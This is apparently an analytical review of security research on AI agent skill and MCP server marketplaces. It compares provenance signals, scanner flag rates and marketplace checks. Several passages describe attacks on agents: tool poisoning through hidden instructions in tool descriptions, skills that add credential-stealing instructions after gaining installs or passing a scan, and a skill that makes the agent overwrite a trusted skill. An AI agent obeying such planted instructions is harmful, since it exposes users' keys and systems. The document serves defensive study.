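Koc and colleagues argue that whether to trust a skill depends on its declared purpose, the access it requests and the setting in which it runs, as well as its code. A high-risk skill can still be legitimate if its author documents it properly, signs it and uses it in a suitable setting.

One example skill copies a user's meeting notes to local files using the login session already on the computer. It received SkillSpector's maximum risk score of 100, but its verdict was clean because it openly does what it describes. A skill that used the same session without disclosing it would look much like credential theft.

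The study's risk categories show the same problem. Koc and colleagues note that SkillSpector's data-exfiltration category (sending data out) appeared in more clean skills (1,196) than suspicious ones (996). Because there are many more clean skills, the rate is actually lower among them, at 2.9% compared with 3.9% of suspicious skills, but the category still barely separates the two groups. Dangerous code execution separates them better, appearing in 0.7% of clean skills and 5.2% of suspicious ones.

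Knowing the author isn't enough to judge an extension either. A well-known OpenClaw maintainer published a skill for controlling Roku television devices, but ClawScan still marked it suspicious because it also accepted commands through Telegram, a messaging service, without explaining this clearly. Koc and colleagues think the maintainer's intentions were honest.

### Using origin to sort the alarms

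The dispute over whether to inspect content or check origin matters most after a scanner has flagged a skill. Most of these alarms are false at realistic base rates, so knowing who published each flagged skill might help reviewers decide which to read first.

A rough calculation shows how much a provenance signal could help content inspection. AgentTrap's judge flagged 88% of malicious skills and 4% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 22. If 157 of 98,380 skills are malicious, about 3.4% of its alarms would be correct. The hypothetical "new account" signal fires on 60% of malicious skills and 11% of others. With that signal added, about 16% of alarms on skills from new accounts would be correct, compared with 1.6% on skills from older accounts. Reviewers who read only the flagged skills from new accounts would see about 53% of all malicious skills. The combined figures assume that the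 two signals make independent errors, which nobody has established.

Several studies of software packages have measured what each kind of evidence adds. When Zhou and colleagues added code and installation behaviour to metadata, their classifier's error rate fell by more than half. The gain was smaller in the package-confusion experiments by Li and colleagues, where adding package contents to names and metadata left the F1 score at 0.93 on the documented attacks and raised it from 0.77 to 0.80 on the harder cases. *DySec* (2025) cites earlier work in which detectors that combined metadata and code raised fewer false alarms than those that used only one. All these tests used samples with a much higher proportion of malware than a registry receives.

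No comparable measurement seems to exist for skills, although researchers have begun to check scanner alarms against the repository a skill comes from. ClawScan combines origin with content, and 50 of its 206 malicious verdicts (24.3%) went to skills that no scanner had flagged. Koc and colleagues attribute those verdicts to provenance, metadata and moderation context. They didn't rerun the review without that context, so the figure shows how often it drove a verdict, not how often the verdict was right. Some malicious verdicts also reflect marketplace policy, such as one for a browser-automation skill that openly advertises getting around websites' bot checks but may not harm the person who installs it.

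Sorting alarms by origin also has a drawback that the calculation leaves out. A stolen account keeps its age and reputation, so an alarm on a newly hijacked extension would be reviewed last.

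## Whether the signals separate bad skills and MCP servers from good ones

Sorting alarms by origin helps only if bad extensions tend to come from different sources than good ones. Four studies from 2026 compared skills or MCP servers on signals such as stars, age and upkeep, and a fifth confirmed that a set of skills was malicious. The first four disagree about popularity and found little or no benefit from upkeep. They are very weak evidence about malice, because most of the extensions they counted as bad are carelessly made or merely powerful.

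### What counted as bad

Liu, Wang and colleagues searched 31,132 skills for 14 risky patterns and had a language model judge the matches. To check this detector, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand, and 86.7% of its flags on those skills were correct. A correct flag means only that the skill contains the pattern, which may be mild.

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. To compare popular skills with others, they used 62,219 skills on Skills.sh, a marketplace that displays the results of several outside scanners. They counted a skill as flagged if any scanner had flagged it, which is a loose standard because scanners seldom agree. Five tools had all scanned 27,111 of the skills. At least one tool flagged 8,402 of these, and only one tool flagged 6,032 of those 8,402.

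The main evidence on these signals for MCP servers is a census, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026). It covered all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Kraishan downloaded source code for 14,353 of them and searched it for 31 patterns, then checked 294 of the findings by hand and judged 56% to be real. Most servers with a serious finding were flagged for accepting network connections too freely, for example without requiring a login.

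For *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), Pandey, Singh and colleagues had a language model read every file in 6,309 skills from skillsmp.com and ClawHub and score each for malicious intent. Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, which builds the scanner they used. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were offensive security tools, which can have legitimate uses.

| Study | Sample | What counted as bad | Share that was bad |
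|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 skills | At least one of 14 risky patterns | 26.1% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 62,219 skills | A flag from at least one scanner | 19.3% |
| Kraishan | 14,353 MCP servers | At least one serious weakness pattern | 11.1% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills | A score of 0.5 or more for malicious intent | 5.4% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 skills | Harmful behaviour plus evidence of intent | 0.16% |

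Only Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed that skills were malicious, and they did not compare the origins of malicious and harmless skills. The other four rates mostly measure something other than malice, so a gap in them between popular and obscure skills is weak evidence about malice. If malicious skills are as rare on Skills.sh as in the Liu and Chen data, Skills.sh has about 100 of them, while scanners flagged 12,004 skills. Even if all 100 came from obscure repositories, they would raise the flag rate for those repositories by less than 0.2 percentage points, so harmless skills would have to account for the rest of any larger gap.

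### Stars, installs and downloads

The table compares the flag rates of the most popular group and a less popular group in each sample. Some of the comparison rates are calculated from the published figures.

| Sample | Popular group | Flagged | Comparison group | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | More than 100 stars | 35.2% | All others | 46.1% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | More than 1,000 stars | 21.4% | All others | 19.0% |
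| Holzbauer and colleagues | More than 1,000 installs | 16.2% | All others | 19.3% |
| Pandey and colleagues, skillsmp.com | Highest of three star bands | 6.6% | Lowest band | 5.8% |
| Pandey and colleagues, ClawHub | Highest of three download bands | 2.0% | Lowest band | 4.6% |
| Kraishan | Tenth of servers with the most stars | 7.5% | Tenth with the fewest | about 10.7% |

Popular extensions did better in four comparisons and worse in two. The widest gap, between 35.2% and 46.1%, is also hard to interpret because Liu, Wang and colleagues do not name the sample it comes from. It can't be all 31,132 skills, because their overall rate of 26.1% would have to lie between the rates of the two groups, and it is below both.

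The figures do fit a smaller set of 1,218 skills that the team sorted by function, where the overall rate was 38.7%. If they come from that set, about two-thirds of its skills were from repositories with more than 100 stars. The team deliberately overrepresented skills with scripts (40% of the set, compared with 11.5% of all skills), and those get flagged more often. If popular repositories contributed fewer of them, that alone could produce the gap. At face value, having 100 stars or fewer raises the odds of a flag by about 35% over the set's average, which is a weak signal.

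Holzbauer and colleagues found that scanners had flagged 21.44% of skills from repositories with more than 1,000 stars, compared with 19.29% of all skills on Skills.sh. Popular projects look much worse when whole repositories are counted. At least one skill was flagged in 45.89% of all repositories, 50.76% of those with more than 1,000 stars, and 61.40% of those with more than 1,000 installs. They attribute this to the number of skills in a repository. Repositories with more than 1,000 stars had about 15 scanned skills each, twice the average, and each one is another chance of a flag. If every skill had an independent 19.29% chance of being flagged, a repository with five skills would have a 66% chance of containing at least one flagged skill.

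Scanners may also flag popular skills more often because popular skills do more. Pandey and colleagues gave each skill a separate score for the damage its abilities could do, whatever its author intended. On skillsmp.com, the share of skills that carried such a risk rose from 35.5% in the lowest star band to 42.6% in the highest. On ClawHub, it rose with downloads from 62.4% to 69.6%. A scanner that reacts to what a skill can do will therefore flag popular skills more often, even if their authors are no more malicious.

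Their scores for malicious intent show a different pattern. The rate on skillsmp.com showed no trend, at 5.8%, 7.4% and 6.6% from the lowest star band to the highest. On ClawHub it fell from 4.6% to 2.9% to 2.0% as downloads rose. This is the closest any of the studies comes to showing that popular skills are less often malicious, but the evidence is weak. The 2.0% is about ten skills, and only the difference between the highest and lowest bands is statistically reliable. The sample also leaves out both the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone uses. Removal bias could produce the same pattern, since a malicious skill with thousands of downloads has had more chances to be reported and deleted.

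For MCP servers, Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of findings (rank correlation 0.008). When Kraishan divided the servers into ten equal groups by stars, serious findings were most common in the second-lowest group, at 18.6%. Kraishan suggests that these servers are visible enough for people to deploy them but not for anyone to review them.

That explanation doesn't work. Each group had about 1,435 servers, and 7,156 servers had no stars, so the two lowest groups must consist entirely of servers with no stars. Popularity therefore doesn't explain the difference between them. For the same reason, the table's last row compares the most popular servers with an arbitrary portion of those with no stars.

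In Kraishan's regression, which holds code size and repository age constant, a server with 1,000 stars had about a fifth of the odds of a serious finding that a server with none had. The raw correlation hides this because popular servers tend to be larger, and larger ones have more findings. It is therefore reasonable to prefer the server with far more stars when two are similar in size and age, but few choices will be like this because the median server had one star. Even with six characteristics, the regression explained little of the variation between servers (a pseudo-R-squared of 0.05, where 0 means that the characteristics add nothing).

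The size effect may partly come from the scanner, because more code gives its patterns more chances to match something harmless. Nearly half of the findings that Kraishan checked were false positives.

### Upkeep and repository age

Upkeep had the best evidence of any habit on npm, but it did not help identify risky skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues found risky patterns in 41.4% of skills with a commit in the previous 90 days and 43.7% of the rest (odds ratio 0.91, p = 0.47). They suggest that recent changes usually add features and seldom involve a security review.

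The test seems to have covered roughly a thousand skills, although Liu, Wang and colleagues give the sample as 31,132. Both rates are again well above 26.1%, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.71 to 1.17, is far too wide for a sample of 31,132 divided at all evenly. With an interval this wide, the true rate for recently updated skills could be anywhere from about 35% to 48%, so upkeep could still have a moderate effect in either direction.

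The timing also makes it unclear how any skill could count as inactive, unless its files were older than the skill format. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and the team collected its data in December. Adding a skill to a repository takes a commit, so nearly every repository should have had a commit in the 90 days before the data was collected.

Kraishan repeated the test on MCP servers with a 180-day limit and also found no clear association. The odds ratio was 1.04, or 1.22 after adjusting for size, age and other characteristics, and both intervals include 1. But the typical repository had changed 16 days before the census, so there were few neglected servers to compare with the rest. Having a licence was not associated with a difference either (odds ratio 1.01). Archived projects, which their owners have frozen, had about 50% higher odds of a serious finding.

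The results differ from npm's partly because the studies measured different things. The npm studies counted known vulnerabilities, which accumulate in a neglected package's dependencies. The patterns in skills and MCP servers are mostly things an author wrote, such as a script that runs with administrator rights, so leaving a skill alone doesn't add more of them.

Older MCP servers had slightly more findings (a rank correlation of 0.087). In Kraishan's regression, a tenfold increase in repository age roughly doubles the odds of a serious finding. People who find a long history reassuring would expect the opposite, but the outcome measured is again careless configuration. Old repositories may well be careless more often and new ones malicious more often.

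### Account age and prolific publishers

Liu, Wang and colleagues profiled skill authors and found a median account age of 8.5 years, with 11% of accounts under a year old. These figures combine publishers of good and bad skills. The team did not report separate flag rates for new and old accounts, which are needed to test account age as a signal.

The closest evidence is a list of the 15 most prolific publishers, who account for 11.3% of the skills. Their combined flag rate was 27.9%, close to the overall 26.1%, so publishing a lot doesn't predict risk by itself. Thirteen of the 15 had rates between 17% and 34%, and the other two had 55.8% and 72.0%. The account with 55.8% was 68 days old, which hints that newer accounts may be riskier, but one account isn't enough to establish that.

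The team also built a score to find suspicious authors. An author gets:

- 2 points for an account less than six months old
- 2 points for having neither followers nor a profile text
- 1 point for having fewer than three repositories
- 3 points for each high-risk skill, such as one with disguised code or confirmed theft of credentials

Authors with five or more points counted as suspicious. The team reports that these 753 authors (14.1%) published a disproportionate share of the vulnerable skills.

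That finding is circular because risky skills are part of the score. An author with two high-risk skills counts as suspicious regardless of profile, while an author with none must have all three profile traits. The suspicious group would therefore contain more vulnerable skills than average even if account age, followers and repositories had no connection with risk.

The published counts suggest that risky skills mattered a lot in labeling authors suspicious. An author without a high-risk skill could be labeled suspicious only if their account was less than six months old, and only 584 authors had accounts under a year old. So at least 169 of the 753 suspicious authors qualified with the help of their skills. But the team elsewhere attributes its 87 high-risk skills to only 71 authors, so the score must have used a looser definition of high risk.

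A fair test would score authors on the three profile traits alone and compare the skills published by high and low scorers. Liu, Wang and colleagues have the data to do this. They recommend that marketplaces extend trust gradually according to account history, which may be sensible, but their results don't yet support it.

### From 98,380 skills to 157 confirmed cases

Testing whether origin predicts malice requires skills that are known to be malicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues found theirs in three steps:

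1. They searched all 98,380 skills for 14 patterns from known attacks, using text rules and a language model that read the instruction files. This left 4,287 candidates.
2. They ran every candidate in an isolated container with fake login keys, several times with different inputs. In 762 cases the skill did something suspicious, such as sending the fake keys out, contacting an undocumented address, unpacking hidden code or trying to gain administrator rights.
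3. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and compared what each skill did with what it claimed to do. They confirmed 157 that both rated as probably or definitely malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with sensitive jobs, such as password managers and security testers.

None of the three steps considered who had published a skill, so the 157 are a better set for testing provenance signals than ClawScan's malicious verdicts. Those verdicts already take origin into account, so a test against them would partly measure ClawScan's own assumptions.

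One actor made 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%), which weakens the set. Each of the 85 posed as a tool for a different brand, and all shared the same 26 lines of reassuring text. For any question about authors, they count as one case. The remaining skills, about 72, aren't fully independent either, since one family with shared infrastructure spans three publishers.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the other 72 skills came from 72 separate accounts, of which eight (11%) were under a year old, the same share as among skill authors in general. Account age would then have no connection with malice among them. The result of counting skills still depends almost entirely on the age of the large actor's account:

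| If the large actor's account was | Malicious skills from new accounts | Malicious authors with new accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Under a year old | 93 of 157 (59%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| More than a year old | 8 of 157 (5%) | 8 of 73 (11%) |

Counting skills would make new accounts look five times as common among malicious skills as among authors in general if the account was new, but half as common if it was old. Counting each author once puts the share of new accounts at about 11% or 12% either way. With only 73 authors, that estimate is rough, since 8 in 73 is consistent with a true share from about 6% to 20%.

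MalSkillBench has the same problem, since two accounts published most of its real-world malicious skills.

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested two surface signals and concluded that neither is useful. Malicious skills often had harmless names, such as math-calculator, and the length of a skill's instruction file did not correlate with its number of vulnerabilities. But they measured that correlation only among the 157 malicious skills, so it doesn't show whether length separates malicious skills from harmless ones.

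### Which marketplace a skill comes from

The marketplace that hosts a skill is also a provenance signal, but the large actor distorts this comparison too. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 136 malicious skills among 73,193 on skillsmp.com (0.19%) and 21 among 25,187 on skills.rest (0.08%), so skillsmp.com looks more than twice as risky. The actor's label in the dataset suggests that all 85 of its skills were on skillsmp.com. Without them, the rate there drops to 0.07%, slightly below that of skills.rest.

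Pandey and colleagues compared two skill marketplaces. According to the marketplaces' documentation, skillsmp.com scans skills automatically at installation, while ClawHub requires no review before publication. Skills with signs of malicious intent were still more common on skillsmp.com (6.6%) than on ClawHub (3.6%).

Pandey and colleagues decline to rank the two marketplaces, with good reason. The ClawHub rate was 6.3% in a sample of 862 skills and fell to 3.6% when they added 1,500 more, chosen by downloads. The rate among the added skills must have been about 2%. If the choice of skills can change the rate that much within one marketplace, the difference between the two could easily come from sampling.

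The uneven spread of skills across publishers adds to the uncertainty. The median publisher in the sample had one skill, but the largest had 266, and only 345 skills in the whole sample had any sign of a threat. If a publisher that large specialised in offensive tools, it could by itself determine a marketplace's rate of skills with signs of a threat.

The scanner's verdicts are also uncertain. When the team scanned 89 skills a second time, 84% got the same verdict. The scanner flagged 336 skills by reading their files or running them, but the two methods agreed on only 11. Human reviewers read 140 of the skills with a benign verdict and found no missed threats, a result still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 2%. Across 5,971 such skills, that would mean up to 125 missed threats, compared with the 338 skills the scanner flagged. Human review of those 338 was unfinished, so the share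 of false alarms is unknown.

### Whether a skill fits its repository

Holzbauer and colleagues checked whether a flagged skill makes sense in the project around it, rather than whether its repository is old or popular. A skill that logs in to servers and restarts programs looks alarming on its own but ordinary inside a company's deployment project.

They began with skills that both Cisco's Skill Scanner and their own language-model prompt had rated risky. They left out ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub repository, and skills at the top level of a repository. From the rest they drew 3,000 at random and could download the repositories for 2,887.

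These repositories were mostly small and obscure. Among them, 43.4% had no stars and 66.5% had no forks (copies that other developers make to work on), though 47.4% had changed within the last week. Holzbauer and colleagues compared them with 1,500 random repositories, drawn from each marketplace in the same proportions, and found no distinctive differences in size, age, activity or popularity.

The team's later analysis found that nearly all of the 2,887 flagged cases were harmless, so the test mostly compared harmless repositories with random ones. The random group probably also included many repositories with flagged skills, since almost half of those on Skills.sh had at least one. The result therefore doesn't prove that metadata can't identify malicious skills. It does show that false alarms aren't concentrated among young or unpopular projects, so a reviewer wouldn't filter them out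 by dismissing alarms on established projects and pursuing those on obscure ones.

The team then gave each case a repository-context score out of 100, made up of two parts:

score = 0.7 × codebase score + 0.3 × metadata score

The codebase score comes from a language model that reads up to 200 lines of the skill file and README and up to three other files. It grades whether the skill and the project have the same subject and similar code, whether the README fits, whether other evidence supports the skill and whether the repository itself looks malicious. The metadata score covers age, activity, size and popularity. The codebase score averaged 65.1 and the metadata score 42.9, for a combined score of about 58. The analysis cost about one cent per skill, so a marketplace could afford to run it regularly.

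After this analysis, only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Their metadata scores were nearly the same as the other cases' (41.1 on average versus 42.9), but their codebase scores were clearly lower (51.5 versus 65.2). Agreement between the code and its stated purpose was therefore more informative than age and popularity.

Some of that difference is built in, because the codebase score includes a grade for looking malicious. The metadata score is a fairer test because it wasn't used directly to choose the 15 cases, but so few cases could reveal only a large effect.

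The 0.52% may also be too low, because a case counted as suspicious only if the skill matched its repository and the repository looked bad. This rule would miss a malicious skill that somebody had added to an honest, unrelated project. In 121 cases the combined score was below 40, which the team interprets as a weak link to the repository or an immature project, but at most 15 of these cases can be among the suspicious ones. Two researchers checked a random sample of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all 18 that were still online to be benign. The sample is so small that the true share of bad repositories among those flagged could still be as high as about 15%.

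A repository can also change hands after being scored, and the same team found listed skills whose abandoned repositories a stranger could have claimed.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared confirmed malicious extensions with harmless ones that were otherwise alike. Liu, Chen and colleagues assembled 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills to test their detector. They drew the harmless skills at random from those that fit none of their patterns, without matching them to the malicious ones on upload date, category or abilities. They didn't compare the two groups on account age, stars or upkeep.

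Researchers disagree about how many MCP servers are malicious. Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in a tool's description to steer the agent. Hasan and colleagues, cited by Liu, Wang and colleagues, found it in 5.5% of the servers they studied in 2025. Kraishan found none in 14,353 servers and concludes that the rate is at most 0.03%. That limit is too low because the scanner could extract tool descriptions from only 4,238 of 13,051 repositories. Counting only those repositories, the rate could be as high as 0.09%, still far below 5.5%.

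*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) covers 67,057 servers in six registries and reports 833 with exploitable flaws and 18 with suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions. It mainly studies how attackers can get a server into a registry, take over an existing one and manipulate the agent that uses it, so these counts don't show whether certain kinds of author are riskier. Even if all 18 servers were malicious, comparing their authors with those of other servers would detect only very large differences.

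A proper test for skills would count each malicious publisher or campaign once and match it with several harmless publishers who uploaded similar skills to the same marketplace in the same week. It would record every signal as of the day of upload, before anyone could install, star or report the skill. The matched skills need similar abilities because a harmless skill that only gives writing advice differs from a credential thief in too many ways to be a useful comparison.

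A test with about 73 independent malicious publishers could detect a fairly weak signal. If 11% of harmless publishers had new accounts, the test would usually detect a difference if at least around 23% of malicious publishers did, a likelihood ratio of about 2. It would often miss weaker signals.

Until somebody runs such a test, the likelihood ratio of a new account is unknown. It could be 5.5, as in the hypothetical example, which would help reviewers decide which alarms to read first. It could also be 1, in which case sorting alarms by account age would only delay the review of malicious skills from older accounts. The evidence on stars is no better, because the studies counted them after the skills had been public for some time. By then, harmless skills had had time to attract users, and marketplaces had removed some of the malicious ones.

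None of the four studies that compared extensions on provenance signals examined the number of maintainers, disclosure policies, signatures or build attestations. Anyone who uses these to judge a skill is relying on evidence from package registries, where their effect on malice is also mostly unmeasured.

The main obstacle to this test is access to data. Liu, Chen and colleagues withhold skill authors' names and the addresses of malicious repositories, though researchers can apply for the full samples. All 157 skills are no longer on the marketplaces, and some of the accounts that published them may be gone too. A marketplace that hosts its own skills, such as ClawHub, could run the test more easily if it keeps the upload dates and publisher records of the skills it removes.

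## What agent marketplaces check and how easily each signal is faked

People choosing an extension depend on what its marketplace checks and displays. The rules differ widely between marketplaces, and several changed during 2026. Attackers and security researchers have faked or borrowed most of the resulting signals, often for free.

### What each marketplace requires

In March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues compared ClawHub and Skills.sh with a third marketplace, SkillsDirectory, which lists skills kept on GitHub. The table adds later rules from the operators. ClawHub's rules come from OpenClaw's *Publishing* and *Moderation and Account Safety*, as they stood on 25 November 2026. The Skills.sh rules come from the site's own description and from its operator, the web-hosting company Vercel.

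| | ClawHub | Skills.sh | SkillsDirectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills on 9 March 2026 | 18,412 | 86,800 | 36,109 |
| Where the files are | On ClawHub | In the author's GitHub repository | In the author's GitHub repository |
| Publisher's login | GitHub account | None | GitHub account |
| Control over names | A plugin's prefix must match its owner | Whoever holds the GitHub account name | Whoever holds the GitHub account name |
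| Checks | Automated scans before a release appears | Audits by outside scanners and a review by a language model | Moderated submissions and more than 50 scanning rules |
| What users see | Scan verdict and risk level | Source repository, install count and audit results | Scan result |
| Share flagged, March 2026 | 46.8% | 23.0% | 6.0% |

The last row shows that a clean result means little unless you know which marketplace's scanner produced it. SkillsDirectory's rules cleared 94% of its skills, while ClawHub's scanners cleared about half. The differences between their skills are too small to explain a gap this size, since many skills appear on more than one marketplace.

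Skills.sh has no publisher accounts. A skill appears there once someone installs it using the site's command-line tool with usage reporting on. ClawHub requires an account, and in early 2026 it accepted only GitHub accounts at least a week old. It seems to have raised the limit by April, when a user-written guide on ClawHub quoted an error message that required an account at least 14 days old. OpenClaw's publishing and moderation rules for November include no minimum, so it is unclear whether the 14-day limit still applies. Either limit stops only people who want to publish right after opening an account.

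In February 2026 the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it audited on ClawHub (12%), and two weeks later its count had reached 824, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026). ClawHub has since tightened other rules. In July, OpenClaw's *Publishing* said only that new releases "may" stay out of normal download pages until review finished. By November, OpenClaw was holding back every release until it passed its scans. ClawHub also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse and can automatically ban an account after warning it.

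It is hard to tell how much these changes helped. At the end of May, ClawHub's own review rated 206 of 67,453 skills as malicious (0.3%), far below Koi's 12%. But Koi and ClawHub used different standards, ClawHub had grown more than twentyfold since Koi's audit, and the firm hold on new releases came later. Removals clearly had some effect, since only 8 of the 76 malicious skills that Snyk confirmed in its early scan were still on ClawHub when Snyk published the results.

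ClawHub has also adopted trusted publishing, but only for plugins and other packages. Its standard workflow for skills still uses a stored token. A plugin's first release also needs a token, as do releases triggered by a new version tag, so OpenClaw advises developers to keep one available. Developers who follow that advice lose much of the benefit of trusted publishing, because an attacker can still steal the token.

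Anthropic's add-on marketplace for companies has stricter checks for some customers than for others. Novaknown reports that the marketplace opened to small teams in February 2026, and that the malware scanning Anthropic introduced in August covers only its Enterprise plan, which has a 20-seat minimum. Other customers are supposed to read the files themselves, but Team plan administrators can see the names but not the contents of skills that employees create. Anthropic doesn't sign add-ons, and under its directory terms, it "is not obligated to monitor" what developers list.

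Microsoft's marketplace for the code editor VS Code is a useful comparison because it is older and faces much the same problem. Microsoft scans every extension for malware, signs it at publication and uninstalls it from users' machines if it turns out to be malicious. None of the three skill marketplaces in the table advertises any similar removal of installed skills.

When the official MCP registry lists a local MCP server, the package registry that hosts the server's files, such as npm or PyPI, does most of the checks on them.

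### GitHub stars

Stars apply to a whole repository, so every skill in it shares the same count. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes how the security firm AIR used this in a June 2026 test. AIR wrote a skill that claimed to build landing pages with a Google design tool and submitted it to a GitHub repository with about 36,000 stars and 156 skills. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and the skill then shared the repository's star count, although none of those stars had been given for it.

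AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers, and says it reached about 26,000 agents. The skill collected only users' email addresses. Nobody else has confirmed the 26,000, and AIR has a commercial interest because it is launching a marketplace of vetted skills. The skill's stars were borrowed whether or not that figure is right.

Attackers also inflate star counts directly. Check Point Research describes a malware campaign whose GitHub and SourceForge pages had inflated stars, forks, ratings and downloads, probably from networks of fake accounts. On VirusTotal, some of the campaign's files also received votes rating them harmless and comments calling them "safe". A hurried user could easily mistake those comments for the verdicts of VirusTotal's antivirus engines, which are a separate signal.

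Five malicious repositories in a November 2026 campaign against users of coding agents had 2,482 stars between them, according to IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report on AIR's research. AIR suspects that the number is inflated. The average of nearly 500 per repository is well above the 100 stars that Liu, Wang and colleagues used to separate popular skills from the rest. Even if genuine stars indicated safety, a reader couldn't tell from the count whether a repository's stars were genuine.

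None of these accounts gives a price for the stars.

### Install counts

Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* reports that people began trying to inflate their install counts on Skills.sh within days of its launch. The incentive is strong because Skills.sh ranks skills by installs. It also offers authors a badge showing the count for their GitHub pages, so an inflated count can appear outside the marketplace too.

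As a test, Orca Security, a cloud-security company, inflated the install count of its own skill on a prominent skill marketplace that it doesn't name. The marketplace counted installs from reports that anyone could send, without verifying that the skill had been installed. Orca raised the count to several thousand, the skill appeared on the homepage as a popular choice, and real users then installed it.

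The test skills sent back only the address and name of each machine that ran them, and Orca's log shows that they reached users on different networks. Orca doesn't say how many users there were, so the test shows that inflating install counts can attract victims, but not how many more victims a given number of fake installs brings. The marketplace eventually flagged the skill.

Only 755 of the 62,219 Skills.sh skills in the data from Holzbauer and colleagues, about 1.2%, had more than 1,000 installs. With several thousand installs, Orca's skill would have been among the most installed in a marketplace with a similar distribution.

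Vercel responded with an AI agent that looks for unnatural patterns in the install records. Real installs rise after a tweet or a tutorial and fall at night, while faked ones tend to arrive evenly around the clock. The agent also looks for too many installs per user, simultaneous surges across supposedly unrelated repositories, and growth with no explanation elsewhere on the web. It recommends reducing the install count or dropping the skill from the rankings, and a person confirms or rejects the recommendation. Skills.sh also removes duplicate installs every hour.

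Vercel gives no figures for how many faked counts this caught or missed. A later case suggests that high install counts are still a poor guide to safety. Researchers at Zenity Labs found attackers on Skills.sh who copied existing skills, waited until the copies had many installs and then added instructions to steal login keys. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. That total counts installs, not people, and Zenity couldn't say how many people fell victim. Even if most of the installs were genuine, the high count didn't mean the skills were safe.

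Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported. This stopped new installations, but anyone who already had one of the skills must delete it by hand.

Signing and scanning don't stop attackers from inflating download counts. Koi Security traced a set of malicious editor extensions to one attacker, whose extensions had 2.7 million recorded downloads on the VS Code marketplace and more than 200,000 on Open VSX, a rival marketplace. Koi thinks many of the downloads were fake but a significant portion were real.

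### Official-looking names

ClawHub plugins can have a prefix that is meant to identify the publisher, such as @openclaw/ for OpenClaw itself. In June 2026 the security company Manifold found that the prefix was unreliable. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 557 of the 1,508 plugins on ClawHub had a prefix, and that 23 of those, including @openclaw/security-gate, used @openclaw/ or @clawhub/ although they belonged to unrelated accounts. These were 4.1% of the plugins with a prefix and 1.5% of all plugins.

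All 23 plugins could run code, but Manifold read them by hand and found nothing malicious. According to a report on HEAL Security, they belonged to 15 accounts, some of which held several. Some of the publishers may have thought that @openclaw/ was the right label for a plugin made for OpenClaw.

ClawHub already had a rule against squatting on its official prefixes, but hadn't enforced it for every package already published, according to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*. ClawHub unlisted all 23 plugins by 19 June and created a process for disputed names. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* lists the proof it accepts, including control of a matching GitHub organisation, web domain or npm prefix.

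This fix worked for the 23 plugins, and OpenClaw's current rules reject any plugin whose prefix belongs to somebody else. ClawHub also rejects words such as "official", "verified" and "trusted" as topic labels. But a prefix only helps people who know the right one, and the prefix rule can't stop a stranger from publishing a plugin with a reassuring name under their own prefix.

The problem is worse for skills. On the marketplace that Orca tested, installing a skill silently replaced any skill of the same name on the user's machine, even one by a different author. One of Orca's test skills looked harmless but led the agent to install a second skill, which overwrote a widely used one from the marketplace's operator. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that someone was apparently holding for later attacks.

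Skills.sh offers a list of official first-party skills, which its *API Reference* describes as curated. For a user who only wants skills from well-known companies, such a list is probably more useful than any name or prefix, since an attacker can't join it by choosing a clever name. But it leaves out the individual authors who publish most skills.

### Abandoned account names

A GitHub user who renames an account gives up the old name. If a marketplace still points to that name, a stranger could register it and publish different files in place of the original skill. To prevent this, GitHub permanently retires a repository's name, but only if the repository had enough downloads before the rename.

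Holzbauer and colleagues looked for skills exposed in this way and found 121, which pointed to seven repositories:

| | Skills.sh | SkillsDirectory |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories a stranger could have claimed | 5 | 2 |
| Skills pointing to them | 77 | 44 |
| Most stars on any of them | 48 | 159 |

The researchers registered the old account names, checked whether GitHub would let them recreate the repositories, and stopped there. They have kept the names so that nobody else can use them.

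Seven is a minimum, since the team tested only repositories with five or more stars because registering GitHub accounts is manual work. Most of the exposed skills were obscure, with a median of 25 downloads on Skills.sh, but one had 2,032. An attacker who took over that listing would presumably have kept its install count and apparent age.

ClawHub avoids the problem because it distributes its own copies of the files. SkillsDirectory also offers downloads from its website, but its command-line tool fetched skills from GitHub at the time. Holzbauer and colleagues reported the problem to the marketplaces and recommended that they distribute the files themselves, as ClawHub does. The researchers also reserved the seven names, which closed those gaps, but new ones can open whenever an author renames an account.

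Marketplaces that link to skills without keeping copies often have outdated links. About 21,800 skills listed on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, roughly a fifth of their total, were missing from the linked repositories. Most of these links are simply dead, but a marketplace that doesn't detect missing skills is also unlikely to detect when a repository changes owners.

### Clean scan results

Marketplaces display scan results as a sign of safety, but an unsafe skill can still show a clean result, for example if its publisher changes it after the scan. Orca published a harmless skill, waited for it to pass, and then added malicious instructions. The marketplace scanned skills once when they first appeared and again when they became popular, so in between, users saw the old clean result beside the malicious version.

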